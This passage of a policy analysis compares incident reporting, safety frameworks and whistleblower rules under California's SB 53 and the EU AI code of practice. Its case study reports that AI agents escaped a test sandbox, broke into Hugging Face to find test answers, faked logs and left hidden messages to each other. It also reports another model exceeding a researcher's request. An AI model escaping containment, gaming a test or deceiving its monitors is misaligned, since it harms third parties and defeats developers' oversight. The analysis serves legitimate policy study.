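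Newsom replied that the law struck the right balance by working with AI companies without "submitting to industry", as Gutierrez reported in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he also presented the law as a blueprint for other states and that supporters called it a critical first step. The Legislature defended the law by arguing that companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

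Edwards was right about testing, except that a company must run any tests it commits to in its own framework. The industry got rid of the audits and most of the fine, but the claim that it got exactly what it wanted is exaggerated, since trade groups objected and OpenAI's request to the governor failed.

### What company frameworks looked like in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared leading companies' published frameworks with the governance rules in the EU code. It used versions of the frameworks dated April to September 2025, so the comparison reflects the companies' policies around the time the EU duties began.

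Anthropic and OpenAI came closest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model, and their decision then went to the board and to a trust that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made recommendations that leadership could reject, but a board committee could reverse leadership's decision. Meta's framework left release decisions to a leadership team but did not specify who was on it.

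xAI's framework did not explain how the company decided on releases, and named no body to oversee the process. It argued that a model's expected benefits could outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Neither Meta's nor xAI's framework mentioned audits. xAI had signed the EU's safety chapter a few weeks before it issued its framework, so it had already committed itself to more than the framework provided. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

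Companies had also been publishing safety information late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and OpenAI did the same with its research tool Deep Research, according to Campos. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Transformer could find no safety information on it. SB 53 now makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to release a frontier model in this way.

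Neither set of rules fully prevents a company from changing its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. In May 2025, ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models so that it no longer covered insider threats. The company said it had reconsidered the risk and now thought protection against outside attackers was sufficient at that level. Campos suspected the company had also found insider threats harder to guard against than expected. He preferred an open change to a broken promise, but wished Anthropic had admitted the difficulty.

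The EU code would make such a change harder to justify today because it explicitly requires protection against insiders. SB 53 would still allow the change, but Anthropic would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. By then, the model could have been on sale for almost three weeks.

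## What a developer must report when something goes wrong

The EU code and SB 53 both require developers to report certain harmful events involving their models to the authorities. The EU code covers more kinds of events and usually sets a shorter deadline. The difference mattered in summer 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems and California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

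### The two reporting duties

The EU safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update this report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then deliver a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days.

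Under SB 53, developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

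The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, if this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model" that kills or injures someone.
4. The use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" by a model to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

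A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

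The July 2025 version of the bill was broader, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it. A developer would have had to report any theft of model weights, even if it hurt no one, and any loss of control that caused only financial damage. It would also have had to report deception without proof that the deception increased catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the reporting of theft and loss of control to cases of death or bodily injury. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

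| Event involving a model | EU code: first report | SB 53: report within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if loss of control injures someone, or the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Only if theft of weights or loss of control injures someone, or the harm is catastrophic |
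| Death | 10 days | Only if it results from theft of weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Injuries as for a death; property damage only in a catastrophe |
| Deception of the developer, with no harm yet | No deadline | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Suppose a criminal uses Developer A's model to plan a poisoning that kills 20 people. A has 10 days to report this to the AI Office. It does not have to tell Cal OES, because nobody stole the model, A did not lose control of it, and the number of victims is below the catastrophic threshold. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that qualify as critical safety incidents.

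SB 53 handles deception better than the EU code because a developer may have to report a model's deception before it causes harm. The EU code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents. A signatory must still consider them when it reassesses its models and its safety framework.

Trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But SB 53 requires only a short statement, which the developer can amend later. The EU code sets a deadline as short as two days, but it lets companies note what they do not yet know.

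Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, but Cal OES may pass them to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government.

### Protection for whistleblowers

A company decides whether an event is reportable, so the state may need employees to come forward when the company misjudges an event or stays silent. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority,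 a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. These provisions do not protect disclosures to journalists.

A developer may not punish a covered employee for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

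Large frontier developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. An employee who uses it gets a monthly update on the company's investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The July bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from going to the Attorney General. The September amendments removed this protection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This was a significant loss because outside evaluators may see the same evidence as a company's own safety staff.

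Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Before the bill passed, Wiener had stressed its ban on retaliation and its anonymous channel, and Anthropic had called the protections clear. The trade groups thought the protections unnecessary because California already protected employees who report illegal conduct, and they considered the "specific and substantial danger" test too subjective.

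"Illusion" is too strong a word for the protections safety staff received. Other employees also keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. A software engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that the company had broken its own safety framework, since that violates SB 53. But if the company's conduct is dangerous but legal, a safety researcher can report it under SB 53, while the engineer cannot rely on the general law, which covers violations of law. Since SB 53 sets few safety standards of its own, a company could do a lot that is dangerous without breaking it.

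In the LessWrong post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) considered SB 53's whistleblower protection relatively good and gave strengthening it a low priority. That judgment is reasonable when the protection is compared with the EU code, which mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. A signatory could point to other examples instead, such as surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The non-retaliation example covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, which would include contractors. The code also leaves the EU's separate whistleblower directive in force.

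### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and reached the open internet. The agents then broke into the developer platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the incident on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was right about three of the four kinds of incident that the law covers.

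Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the break-in hurt anyone. Loss of control has the same requirement, so it doesn't count here either, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. Under the July bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the loss of control if the break-in had cost Hugging Face money.

The catastrophic harm category does not apply either. SB 53's definition describes conduct such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control, but no reported damage comes near $1 billion, and the law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage.

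Deception is harder to dismiss. The agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of a report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Faking logs is a deceptive technique that undermines the developer's monitoring.

SB 53's exception for evaluations does not clearly apply, because it covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave a broader account of the exception, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had not asked them to leave the test environment or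 hide what they were doing. OpenAI could argue that anyone running a realistic hacking test invites the model to get past whatever controls it meets. That reading would exempt most deception during security tests, including deception that nobody had planned to study.

The exception fits an earlier case much better. In April, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, but then went further than the researcher had asked.

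The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the statute does not define. OpenAI could point out that the agents were only trying to get test answers. But about 700 of them joined an attack on another company without any human direction, and a model is more dangerous if it can hide such an attack from its developer. The case for requiring a report is therefore reasonable but not certain.

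Snow also testified before late August, when METR and Redwood published their findings. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it does not address the point about deception.

OpenAI may also have had no duty to report because its models were not frontier models. All four kinds of incident must involve a frontier model, and OpenAI's models may have used too little training compute to qualify, as McCandlish suggested.

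The public evidence is also incomplete. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. A mandatory report to Cal OES would not have answered those questions, because SB 53 requires only a brief description. A final report under the EU code would have had to explain the cause and any failure of safeguards.

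### The same facts under the EU code

The break-in fits the EU code's wording far more easily. A signatory must report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody was injured. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing. The five days would have started once OpenAI knew its models were involved.

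The main uncertainty is whether the duty covers unreleased models. The code requires signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to its preamble, includes development before a model reaches the market. But the AI Act covers only models on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report an incident involving a model it was still testing.

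That argument would not cover every model involved. OpenAI said that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had a clear duty to report that model's part in the attack. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, so it evidently did not think it had a complete account.

OpenAI had already disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to the same report.

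In California, the public learned of most of these events because companies chose to disclose them. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had reported no similar events, though some may have occurred.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in because it gave the state several ways to get involved. He is probably right about reporting, if the models were large enough. SB 1047 would have required a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An incident could qualify if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill also started from a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it might have missed the same models as SB 53.

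It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, argued that California could have begun mandatory audits by then and required companies to take extra measures against loss of control. Audits might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. The required shutdown capability would have helped only after OpenAI realised what its agents were doing, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before then.

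### Proposals to strengthen the law

At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the break-in. Even if the incident was not reportable, he could bring a case under SB 53 if OpenAI failed to follow its own safety framework. That framework must cover the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use.

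On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone, or one that deceived only its developer.

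Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. His objection would matter mainly if California extended the monitoring duty to developers below the $500 million revenue threshold.

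On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked them how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", have outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks, and require a "kill switch" for emergencies, which SB 1047 would also have required.

The recommendations appeared on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the use of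 AI to design its own successors without human input.

None of these proposals is law yet. Moses pointed out that a California bill normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor, will inherit the proposals. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and her co-authors also concluded in November that California needed to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

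Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised totals for incidents that the office has reviewed. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, will not be included if Cal OES keeps to its view of it.
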